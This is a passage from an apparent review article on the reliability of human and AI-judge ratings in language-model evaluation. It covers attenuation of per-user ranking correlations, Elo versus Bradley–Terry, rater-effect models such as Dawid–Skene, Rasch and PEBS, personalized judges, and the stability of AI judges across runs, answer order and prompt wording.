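Under the Bradley–Terry method, the individual rankings of 66 of the 115 users (57%) had a correlation below 0.1 with the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail most users and are "actively misleading" as a guide to choosing a model. They want leaderboards to publish separate rankings for different kinds of user, such as people who ask technical questions in formal language. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, cites the figures without qualification as evidence that differences between voters can undermine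 an overall ranking.

### What too few votes do to a correlation

A user's personal ranking can differ from the overall one because she has unusual tastes, or because she cast too few votes to reveal them. Each vote compares two models, so a user with 59 votes saw each of the 20 models about six times. A user with the minimum of 25 votes saw each model only two or three times.

Suppose a user would choose a certain model half the time in the long run. Over six votes, its win rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so it could easily come out at 33% or 67%. If the true win rates of the 20 models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability of the observed rates is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.2.

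Unreliable measurements lower correlations, an effect that psychologists call *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first ranking × reliability of the second)

If a user had exactly the same tastes as everyone else, the true correlation between their personal ranking and the overall ranking would be 1. If the personal ranking had a reliability of 0.2 and the overall ranking were perfectly reliable, the observed correlation would be 1 × √(0.2 × 1) = 0.45. Gârbacea and colleagues found a mean correlation of 0.43 for Elo.

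The formula also works in reverse. The last column of the table gives the true correlation that would produce an observed 0.43.

| Reliability of the personal ranking | Observed correlation if tastes were identical | True correlation behind an observed 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

So the Elo result is compatible with both nearly identical and very different tastes, depending on the reliability, which nobody has measured. If the models' true win rates had a standard deviation of 15 points instead of 10, the reliability would be 0.36 and the true correlation about 0.72. Users would then differ noticeably but still mostly agree on which models are better. These calculations are rough, because the formula only approximates rank correlations and some users voted far more than others.

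The share of users with a significant correlation has the same weakness. With 20 models, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be significant. If all users had the same tastes and their rankings had a reliability of 0.2, only about half would reach that threshold, compared with the 43% who did under Elo.

The overall ranking is not perfectly reliable either. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that the top places can depend on very few votes. The broad order appears more stable. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that a single score per model poorly predicts votes between closely related models. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. But correcting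 for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Imperfections in the overall ranking therefore probably explain little of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry on the same votes

Attenuation alone can't plausibly explain the Bradley–Terry correlation of 0.04. To produce a correlation that low from identical tastes, the personal rankings would need a reliability of about 0.002, which is almost pure noise. But differences in taste can't explain why the Elo correlation is so much higher, at 0.43, because both methods used the same votes from the same people. The higher Elo correlation implies that the votes contain information about the overall order that the Bradley–Terry rankings have lost.

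Elo starts every model at the same rating, here 1000, and adjusts the two models' ratings after each vote. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and its new rating is R_A + 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win against an equally rated opponent adds 16 points. If a model wins six votes in a row against opponents rated 1000, its rating climbs only to about 1086, which corresponds to a 62% chance of beating such an opponent. With so few votes, Elo ratings stay close to where they started.

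The Bradley–Terry model has no starting value and finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Raising an unbeaten AI system's score always makes its wins more probable, so its best estimate is infinite. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which one user compares the same two systems several times. The estimated gap between their scores is proportional to ln(wins / losses), which is infinite if there are no losses. One of the paper's remedies replaces the logarithm of each count with a sum of fractions. For six wins and no losses, the gap becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45, which corresponds to a 92% chance of winning.

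A model that appears in only a few of a user's votes will often win or lose all of them. Leaving ties aside, the chance of this is 50% for a model that appears twice and that the user prefers half the time. A model with a true win rate of 80% has a 26% chance of winning six out of six. Bradley–Terry can then rank a model that beat two weak opponents above one that won nine votes out of ten against strong ones. If several models are unbeaten, their order may depend on where the software stopped increasing their scores. Shrinking the scores toward a common value would prevent this.

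*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later changed to Bradley–Terry, which has a firmer statistical basis and provides confidence intervals. That was a sensible choice for a large pool of votes, but Bradley–Terry isn't necessarily the better method for one person's 59 votes.

Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the difference in the opposite way. They suggest that Bradley–Terry captures individual preferences that Elo averages out, and that Elo's correlation is higher because it smooths each user's ranking toward the overall ranking. But they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's own votes, with every model starting at 1000. Starting the models equal pulls their ratings toward each other, not toward the overall ranking, so it can't create agreement with that ranking.

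Sparse votes may not fully explain a correlation of 0.04. Good models are more likely than bad ones to win all their votes, so extreme scores should usually place good models above bad ones. If every model had met every other equally often, Bradley–Terry would rank them by their number of wins. Uneven matches and infinite scores should probably weaken the correlation, but not remove almost all of it. The analysis may also have mishandled models that won or lost all their votes. The paper describes excluding models with missing scores but does not explain how it treated infinite ones.

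### Separating taste from noise

Gârbacea and colleagues report confidence intervals and test whether the average correlation is zero. These results show how precise the average across 115 users is, but not how much each user's ranking would change if that user voted again. The paper does not report a split-half check, which would measure the reliability of the personal rankings, or compare its results with those of simulated users who all have the same tastes.

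Without such a baseline, chance results can look like unusual tastes. Among 115 random orderings of 20 models, the lowest correlation with the overall ranking would typically be nearly −0.6. Yet the paper treats a user with a correlation of −0.55 as someone whom the overall ranking actively misleads.

For a split-half check, researchers would randomly divide each user's votes into two halves, rank the models from each half and correlate the two rankings. They would use the Spearman–Brown formula to convert this correlation into the reliability of a ranking from all the user's votes, which they could then enter into the attenuation formula. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of where people prefer advertisements in chatbot answers, includes a split-half check. It divides the test material into random halves, estimates people's preferences between four positions from each half, and averages the corrected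 correlation over 100 splits. This measures the reliability of the group's preferences, but the same procedure would work for one user's votes.

A simulation would be an even more direct check. Researchers could keep the record of which user compared which models, replace every result with a random draw from the overall Bradley–Terry model, and repeat the analysis. Every simulated user would then have the same tastes. If their personal rankings still correlated with the overall ranking at about 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, the published figures would be no evidence of differences in taste. The simulation would also show whether the software alone can produce the near-zero figure. Both checks need only the existing votes. Researchers could also test whether correlations rise with the number of votes a user cast, as they should if noise is the main problem.

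Gârbacea and colleagues offer other evidence that the personal rankings are not just noise. They trained neural networks to predict a user's ratings of the 20 models from the topics and style of that user's prompts. Compared with predicting the average rating for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. Such predictions should not work if the ratings were pure noise. However, the researchers trained the networks on 97 users and tested them on only 18, and they had chosen the networks' design and settings based on performance on those same 18. Some improvement would therefore be likely even if topic and style were unrelated to users' preferences.

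Differences between groups are easier to establish, because groups have more votes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analysed about 89,000 newer Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. The gaps between models' scores were far larger in rankings fitted to each language separately than in the overall ranking or in rankings fitted to random groups of votes. The random groups are a useful control only if they are as small as the language groups, because Bradley–Terry scores also spread out when there are few votes. The analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes.

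They also calculate that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, because another vote on the same two models went the other way. This could happen even if users didn't have conflicting tastes. If every user had the same 64% chance of choosing the better model in each pair, 36 of every 100 votes would cancel 36 others. Their dataset does not identify voters, so it can't show whether individuals have stable rankings of their own.

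A new study could get better data by collecting more votes from each user on fewer models. If 59 votes on 20 models give a reliability of 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that a user would need about 16 times as many votes, or roughly 940, to reach 0.8. With five models, each model would appear just as often in about 240 votes. Several users should also judge the same answers. Arena users write their own prompts, so two people with identical tastes may rank models differently because one asks about code and the other about poetry.

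Researchers who want only a fair overall ranking need much less data from each person. Aiyer and Shao study how to rank models by their average value to users, which a single vote per user can't always reveal. A user may need to compare the same two models on the same task several times, and they show that the number of comparisons needed grows slowly as the models become closer in value. In one set of simulations, the method that needed the fewest comparisons used an average of between 1 and 2.24 per user and task. The method relies on errors in the individual estimates cancelling out over many users, so it would not produce a reliable ranking for any one of them. It also assumes that a user's repeated votes are independent, although she may remember her earlier choice.

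Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, also ask each user for several comparisons. They use them to choose the top places on a leaderboard so that groups with different preferences are represented, rather than to estimate the average.

### Weak agreement and stable win rates

Many people's votes can rank AI systems reliably even when the voters hardly agree about single outputs. *TIMELINE-BENCH* (Gupta, Arora and Tankala, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a language model with software tools, on 56 tasks that involved turning raw footage into a finished video by following instructions. Three professional editors compared each of the 863 resulting videos with a reference version, without knowing which was which, and said which they would choose for the project. In total, 43 editors gave 2,582 usable judgements.

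Krippendorff's alpha for these judgements was 0.103, so two editors who watched the same pair agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. Alpha was low partly because the editors' answers varied little from pair to pair. They preferred the reference version 83.5% of the time and the agent's version 11.1% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. With those proportions, two editors would give the same answer about 71% of the time by chance.

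Gupta and colleagues then calculated each agent's win-or-tie rate, the share of judgements in which an editor preferred the agent's video or had no preference. The rates ranged from 4.0% for Qwen 3.8 Max to 24.4% for GPT-6 Astra with additional editing advice. To estimate how reliable the rates were, they randomly set aside one of the three judgements for each pair, then calculated all 16 rates once from those judgements and once from the other two per pair. Across 3,000 random splits, the two sets of rates correlated at 0.70 on average.

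Both lists measure the same agents, so the researchers assume that their true correlation is 1 and that attenuation explains the rest. Let ρ be the reliability of the rates from one judgement per pair. By Spearman–Brown, the reliability with two judgements is 2ρ / (1 + ρ), so

0.70 = √(ρ × 2ρ / (1 + ρ))

which gives ρ = 0.63. For three judgements per pair, the reliability is 0.84. This is a *per-system reliability*: it measures how stable the systems' average results are, not how far raters agree about a particular output.

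A rough calculation from the published rates shows how an alpha of 0.103 and a reliability of 0.84 can both be right. The agent that made a video explains only about 3% of the variance in a single judgement. The rest comes from the task, the editor's personal view and occasion noise. But each agent's rate is an average of about 160 judgements on almost the same set of tasks, so most of this other variation cancels out or affects all agents alike. Starting from 3%, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.8 for an average of 160 judgements.

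Like the Arena users, each editor made few judgements, about 60 in total and fewer than four per agent. The attenuation formula suggests that separate rankings for each editor would correlate at only about 0.3 with the overall ranking, even if all 43 editors had the same tastes. Correlations that low would therefore not be enough to show that the overall ranking failed most editors.

The figure of 0.84 estimates what would happen if other editors judged the same videos, but not if the agents attempted other tasks or repeated these. The tasks differed more than the agents did, so the choice of tasks matters. When Gupta and colleagues allowed for the choice of both editors and tasks, the best agent's rate had a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 32%. Six agents had rates between 22% and 25%, and the data aren't enough to rank them reliably. The overall reliability is high largely because some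 agents did much worse than others.

A stable ranking of the agents also gives little reason to trust a label on any one video. Gupta and colleagues compared single editors' judgements with the majority judgement of the other editors who rated the same pair, and found a kappa of only 0.14. Their automated quality test, built from three AI models, did about as well on single videos, with a kappa of 0.15 against the editors' majority. Yet across the 16 agents, task completion rates, which depended largely on that test, had a correlation of 0.93 with the editors' win-or-tie rates. The researchers therefore describe the test as valid for agents but not for individual videos. A developer who used these labels to train a reward model would need them to distinguish one video from another, which the reliability of 0.84 doesn't measure.

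Nor do the win-or-tie rates reveal whether editors have lasting tastes, because no editor judged the same pair twice.

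## Modelling each rater separately

If a dataset records who gave each label, developers can estimate how each rater differs from the others and allow for this when they use the labels. The methods differ mainly in what they assume raters have in common. Some assume every item has one true label, which some raters get wrong more often than others. Others let raters use the scale differently but assume they would all rank the items in the same order. The least restrictive methods predict each rater's own label.

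### Error rates around one true label

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method of the first kind in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They developed it for patient records, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the true answer. Estimating a rater's accuracy requires the true labels, but finding those labels requires knowing which raters are accurate, so the method starts from a guess and improves the two estimates in turn.

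Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label ten chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. They all agree on three responses. Ana disagrees with the other two on one response, Ben on two and Cleo on four. If the majority is right every time, Ana's accuracy is 0.9, Ben's is 0.8 and Cleo's is 0.6.

These accuracies can be used to estimate how likely each response is to be unsafe. Ana called one response unsafe, while Ben and Cleo called it safe. If it is unsafe, the chance of getting these three labels is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072. If it is safe, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. Assuming that safe and unsafe responses are equally common, the probability that Ana is right is 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.048) = 60%, so the majority is probably wrong.

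| Who disagreed | Responses | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 98% |
| Ana | 1 | 40% |
| Ben | 2 | 77% |
| Cleo | 4 | 96% |

Each rater's new accuracy is the average chance that her or his labels are right. It comes to 0.89 for Ana, 0.76 for Ben and 0.50 for Cleo. This completes one round, and the estimation continues until the numbers stop changing. (The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, so it can represent someone who misses unsafe responses but never flags a safe one.)

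After one round, Cleo's labels have almost no weight. She agreed with Ana on five responses and with Ben on four, about as often as she would have by chance. If she was careless, the method has worked well. But her labels would get the same weight if she had carefully applied a different standard of safety, because the method cannot represent a second standard.

*Latent Collective Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to preference training. When a pair of responses has only one label, the method uses the predictions of the language model being trained in place of other raters' labels. Suppose a rater with an estimated reliability of 0.8 chooses response A, but the model gives A only a 10% chance of being better. The chance that the label is right is then (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%. The method then trains the model toward a 31% preference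 for A instead of 100%, which gives the label less than a quarter of its usual effect.

Labels lose influence when they contradict what the model has already learned. These include both careless mistakes and the labels of a consistent minority. Cao and colleagues accept this, writing that principled disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise" for an algorithm that seeks a single consensus.

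The method raised the trained models' win rates by up to 7 percentage points on two public benchmarks. But the training data contained no rater identities and the researchers treated every label as coming from one person, so these gains are not evidence for weighting individual raters. The researchers tested separate reliabilities only on simulated raters, whose labels they had altered with random errors. Losing a minority view also would not necessarily lower an overall win rate.

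In *NUTMEG*, Ivey and Gauch (2025) try to remove careless labels without removing minority views. Their model uses raters' backgrounds to account for both systematic differences between groups and individual errors within them. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional aggregation did. It can protect a minority view only if disagreements follow the recorded backgrounds, so it would not help Cleo if nobody else in her group shared her standard.

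### Severity and the rating scale

The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where a student's essay may get a lower mark because a strict examiner read it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to AI outputs. For any two neighbouring scores, such as 4 and 5, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher one:

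ln(chance of higher score / chance of lower score) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

Quality describes the output, and difficulty describes the criterion, since some criteria are harder to score well on. Severity is how strict the rater is. The threshold is how much it takes for this rater to move from the lower of two scores to the higher. If an output has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both zero, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 would choose the higher score 82% of the time, while a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time, even though both are responding to the same quality.

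A rater's thresholds also show *centrality*, a habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. If the thresholds are far apart, the rater gives extreme scores only to very good or very bad outputs.

Raters must score some of the same outputs for a model to separate their severity from the quality of the outputs. If one person scores all of system X's outputs and another scores all of system Y's, a gap between the averages could come from the systems or from the raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per output and enough shared outputs to connect all the raters.

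They tested the model on data OpenAI released from an early project on summarizing news articles. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four criteria. Three raters were consistently lenient and three tended to be strict, and one of the strict raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5 scored highest among the language models. After correction for these differences between raters, two language models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including people.

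This reversal is unlikely to come from correcting for severity. Most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they covered, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount, and adjusting for strictness should change the order very little. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint model from the data. Each fit has its own zero point, so quality scores are comparable across sources only if the fits are placed on a common scale, and the paper does not explain how this was done. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the results a proof of concept.

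Even a well-fitted Rasch model adjusts scores to remove the effect of a rater's strictness. It would classify the psychiatrist who gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries as severe, and raise those scores. That is right if the psychiatrist merely used low numbers, but if the answers really were inadequate, the raised scores would hide it.

### An offset and a slope for each rater

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, adjusts an ordinary reward model's scores to each rater's use of the scale by fitting a line for each rater:

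predicted score = slope × reward + offset

The offset measures leniency, and the slope measures how far apart the rater places good and bad responses. With only a few ratings, both estimates are unreliable, since a rater who happened to be in a good mood will look lenient. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate toward the population mean, which statisticians call *shrinkage*:

adjusted offset = w × observed offset + (1 − w) × population mean

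w = between-rater variance / (between-rater variance + error variance)

The weight w is the share of the variance in observed offsets that comes from real differences between raters, so it is a reliability, like the reliability of an average. Suppose the population mean is 0 and a rater's five ratings give an observed offset of +12 points. If the error variance of that estimate is 80 and the between-rater variance is 100, w is 100/180 = 0.56 and the adjusted offset is +6.7. If the same observed offset came from twenty ratings, the error variance would fall to 20 and the adjusted offset would be +10. If it came from one rating, the adjusted offset would be +2.4.

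Raj's main test used the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers. The between-rater variance there is 116, and five ratings leave an error variance of about 110, so the example is close to these values. For each of 1,394 raters, Raj fitted the line to about four-fifths of the ratings and predicted the rest, repeating this until every rating had been predicted.

| Method | Prediction error (points out of 100) | Compared with one line for everyone |
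|---|---|---|
| Reward model without adjustment | 27.13 | 6.3% higher |
| One offset and slope for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate lines without shrinkage | 23.73 | 7.0% lower |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | 8.58% lower |

The error is measured as the root mean square, which gives large errors more weight. The published reduction of 8.58% is relative to using a single offset and slope for everyone. Most of the reduction comes from treating raters separately, and shrinkage adds the last 0.4 of a point. The best method still has an error of about 23 points, so most of the difficulty in predicting a particular rating remains.

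Nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting for leniency. Shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and shrinking the slopes alone by 0.74%. Adjusting the offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they contained no information about the responses. PEBS therefore captures how generously a person scores but hardly anything about what that person likes. If the slope is positive, as it was for all but one rater, the line can't change the reward model's ranking of the responses. The adjusted scores were higher for the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs, exactly the same share as the unadjusted scores.

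This also limits its use for comparisons, where a rater's leniency cancels out. On the MultiPref comparisons, PEBS reduced the error by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. Raj attributes the gap to the five-point answer scale, since the formula assumes normally distributed ratings. But there was probably little leniency to correct.

PEBS did better than a single line for everyone once it had five ratings per person, while separate lines without shrinkage needed about twenty. With three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the single line. Correct weights should not do worse on average than ignoring the rater's own scores, so the formula probably underestimates the error with so few ratings.

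Some of what PEBS learns about a rater does not carry over to later scores or new conversations. The improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from the earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he predicted scores in conversations left out of the training data. A random split can put scores from the same conversation in both the training and test data, and those scores share a subject and perhaps a mood, which makes them easier to predict. On the unseen conversations, P-GenRM, which sorts raters into learned types, reduced the error by 8.13%.

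PEBS also made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Shrinkage reduces error on average by treating unusual estimates as partly due to chance, which makes estimates less accurate for raters who really are unusual. With the variances in the example, a rater whose true offset is −30 would on average get an estimate of −16.7 after five ratings. Raj warns that underrepresented groups may bear this loss of accuracy if their members supply fewer ratings, and recommends checking the effect on minority raters when extreme views matter to a decision.

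Demographic data would not be a good substitute for individual identities here. Of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable relation to the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variance.

### Predicting each person's own label

To represent a rater who prefers B where others prefer A, a model must predict that rater's judgement of each item. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) does this for every rater in a dataset. The developer then chooses a jury, for example by reserving a certain number of seats for women or for people from a community that a decision affects. For each new item, the system repeatedly draws raters who fit the seats, predicts how each would label the item and averages the predictions. The verdict is the median of these averages.

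A jury's verdict is still an average, but someone has to decide openly whose views go into it. Others can then question the makeup of the pool, which is otherwise often an accident of recruitment. The predictions are the weak point, because if a group has supplied few labels, a model tuned to make cautious predictions will predict that its members judge much as everyone else does. Giving that group more seats will then change the verdict little.

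Developers who only need to know how opinions are split may not need to model each person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that a small set of reward models, none of them an outlier, can accurately represent a varied population.

A language model can also imitate one person from examples, without further training. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, using 307 product ideas that AI systems had developed from patents. Experts in language technology, computer science and materials chemistry gave the ideas 3,109 scores across six criteria. They did not score an idea on the later criteria if it was too vague or technically unsuitable.

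The experts agreed poorly. Among those in language technology, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.23 for whether customers need the product to 0.48 for market size. Hirota and colleagues argue that this disagreement is structured, because the experts agreed better on which ideas belonged in the top half. They measured that agreement as the number of ideas in both experts' top halves divided by the number in at least one. However, chance alone would give a score of about 0.33 on this measure but an alpha of 0, so a score higher than alpha does not by itself mean better agreement.

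The comparison between AI judges is better evidence. One judge received only the scoring guide. Another also received up to nine examples scored by other experts, and a third received the same number scored by the expert whose score it had to predict. None of the examples came from the same patent as the idea being scored. The main experiments used four models from the Qwen3 family, and another experiment used GPT-5 mini.

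With only the guide, the Qwen3 judges' agreement with the experts was near zero on many criteria. Adding other experts' scores usually improved agreement, and adding the expert's own scores improved it more on most criteria. The table shows alpha for GPT-5 mini. It also shows the share of an expert's top half that the judge placed in its own top half, taken from the main experiments with nine examples.

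| Criterion | Alpha, others' scores | Alpha, own scores | Top-half overlap, others' scores | Top-half overlap, own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.083 | 0.084 | 59.4% | 63.8% |
| Technical validity | −0.042 | −0.012 | 45.5% | 62.1% |
| Innovativeness | 0.235 | 0.233 | 68.1% | 56.0% |
| Competitive advantage | −0.028 | −0.119 | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Customer need | 0.189 | 0.404 | 61.1% | 61.9% |
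| Market size | 0.048 | 0.257 | 48.6% | 66.7% |

A judge could raise its alpha just by learning that an expert scores low. For example, one expert gave an idea for customizing medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The judge with that expert's examples also gave it a 2, while the judge with other experts' examples gave it a 4, although both described the idea in similar terms. The top-half figures are more informative because an expert's leniency does not affect which ideas are in her top half. Giving a judge the expert's own scores raised the overlap from about chance level to 62% for technical validity and 67% for market size, so the judges had apparently learned something about which ideas each expert preferred.

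The exceptions are innovativeness and competitive advantage. Experts agreed fairly well about innovativeness, with alphas of 0.33 in language technology and 0.46 in materials chemistry, so their colleagues' scores were a good guide. That can't fully explain the exception, because the language-technology experts agreed even more about market size. For competitive advantage, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance with either set of examples. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so small differences between the two judges may be due to chance.

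Hirota and colleagues conclude that experts are consistent with themselves even when they disagree with one another. Experts must be somewhat consistent, because their own past scores were more useful than a colleague's. But no expert scored the same idea twice, and the agreement with personalized judges is too low to suggest very steady standards. Nine examples will also include some careless scores, which a judge may copy as part of the expert's standard. The study did not include a judge given both the expert's own scores and those of colleagues, which would be the closest equivalent to shrinkage.

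Personalized judges also raise a privacy problem because they need each rater's actual scoring history. PEBS needs labels linked to raters to fit its lines, but afterwards it stores only two numbers per rater. Where the labels concern politics, religion or suicide, a scoring history is a record of the rater's opinions, and replacing her name with a code may not hide who she is. Developers could also use the model to predict her opinion on matters she never agreed to judge. Withholding which rater gave each score avoids these problems but rules out the methods described here. HelpSteer2 withholds this information, so when Raj used that dataset he had to treat its five scoring criteria as if they were five raters.

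### Checking and paying raters

Many developers use rater identities for the simpler purpose of finding out which raters work carefully. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare two ways of checking this. In one, an expert labels some of the rater's pairs and the developer counts how often the expert and rater agree. In the other, the rater unknowingly labels some pairs twice.

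They assume that a rater judges a pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. The expected rates of agreement are

with an expert: 1/2 + cη/2

with herself: 1/2 + (1 − δ)η/2

Here c measures how clearly the expert and a careful rater favour the same responses, and δ allows for careful raters who change their minds.

Suppose a careful rater and an expert would each choose the more popular response 70% of the time. Then c = 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16. A rater who is always careful will agree with the expert on 58.0% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time will agree on 56.4%. A developer would need about 10,000 expert checks to tell them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction. If δ is 0.1, the first rater will repeat 95% of their own choices and the second will repeat 86%, and roughly 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart.

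Real pairs are often clearer than this, but Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four public datasets, even an ideal test based on full knowledge of how opinion divided on every pair would need 100 to 500 checks per rater. They point out that a developer with that much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

Checking raters against an expert can also penalize those who hold a minority view. If a careful rater tends to prefer the responses that the expert rejects, c is negative. With c at −0.16, she would agree with the expert on only 42% of pairs if she were always careful, but on 50% if she always chose at random. A developer who dismissed the lowest scorers would therefore dismiss a careful rater like her before one who guessed. Self-consistency checks avoid this problem because they compare a rater's labels only with each other.

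But a careful rater can also have a low repeat rate if her preferences are weak. In the small retest of people's choices between ChatGPT answers, participants repeated 68% of their choices. By the formula, they could have been careful 36% of the time and never changed their minds when careful. It is equally possible that they were always careful but had weak preferences, with δ at 0.64. The value of δ is probably larger when two responses are close in quality, so a rater who happens to receive many close pairs will look less careful than she is. That would weaken an advantage Liu and colleagues see in self-consistency checks, which is that they don't depend on how evenly opinion divides on a pair.

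They also study how to base pay on such checks. With enough checks, pay that rises steadily with the measured agreement comes closer to the ideal result than a single bonus for passing a threshold. However, paying for self-consistency would also reward a rater who always picks the longer response, since she can repeat every choice without reading either one. Only a comparison with someone else's labels would expose her.

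## AI judges as raters

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have a language model score or compare outputs instead. Researchers can give such an AI judge the same item many times without its earlier answers affecting later ones, so they can run the retests that most human datasets lack.

An AI judge's label depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the order of the two responses, and the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next word. To measure reliability, researchers rerun the same prompt, swap the order of the responses, reword the prompt or replace the model, making one change at a time, and they compare the labels with people's. Rerunning the prompt gives an estimate of the judge's occasion noise. Replacing the model shows differences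 that resemble those in leniency and personal views among human raters.

### Running the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare a pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. The *flip rate* for a question is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but each judge was unanimous on about a third of the questions and had a flip rate above 20% on eight others. One question reached 56%. Rates above 50% are possible because the judges could also call a tie.

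The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. On the less stable half of the questions, the flip rate averaged 24%. At that rate, two runs would give different verdicts about 36% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76). The comparisons were hard by design, since both answers to each question were good.

A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and a majority vote of 11 runs did so 95% of the time. Yagubyan counts the mismatches as incorrect outcomes and recommends repeated voting. But both figures measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, so repeated voting can't show whether that verdict is right.

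The experiment also mixes two causes of instability. Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers on each run, so a verdict could change by chance or because the order had changed. At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how OpenAI's servers compute the output, but changes in answer order are at least as plausible a cause. One question still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected if the judge always chose whichever answer came first.

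*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates the effect of answer order from random variation between runs. When four small open-weight judges repeated 100 comparisons with the answers in the same order, no verdict changed. Swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

Other studies also find that AI judges score consistently at low temperatures. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score on all three runs at temperature 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, temperature caused 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. An AI judge's self-consistency therefore depends partly on the temperature the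 researcher chooses.

### Swapping the order and rewording the prompt

Position affects better judges too, though less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading responses. Reversing the order of the responses changed 32.0% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 11.7% to 14.7% of those of four MiniMax models. More accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges). In *LLMAdBench*, eight judges compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% of the time for the most stable judge.

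Developers can show an AI judge each pair of responses in both orders and combine the verdicts, which removes a consistent preference for the first or second position. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the judge has given no usable preference between the responses.

Wording is harder to balance, because a prompt has no natural opposite. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each majority came from only 20 runs and some questions were nearly tied. *Whose Gold?* (2026) changed only the format in which the judge had to give its answer. The judge then agreed with its earlier verdict on just 47.2% of 500 items. The changes were lopsided, with 146 verdicts moving from response A to B and 3 from B to A. Repeating either version of the prompt would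 not remove such a shift.

Researchers need to run both kinds of test on the same items to avoid mistaking run-to-run noise for an effect of the prompt. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) therefore reports how much disagreement each change to the judge adds beyond the disagreement between identical runs. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) assesses individual items by giving five judges six versions of each comparison, including versions with swapped answers or reworded instructions, for 30 judgements per item.

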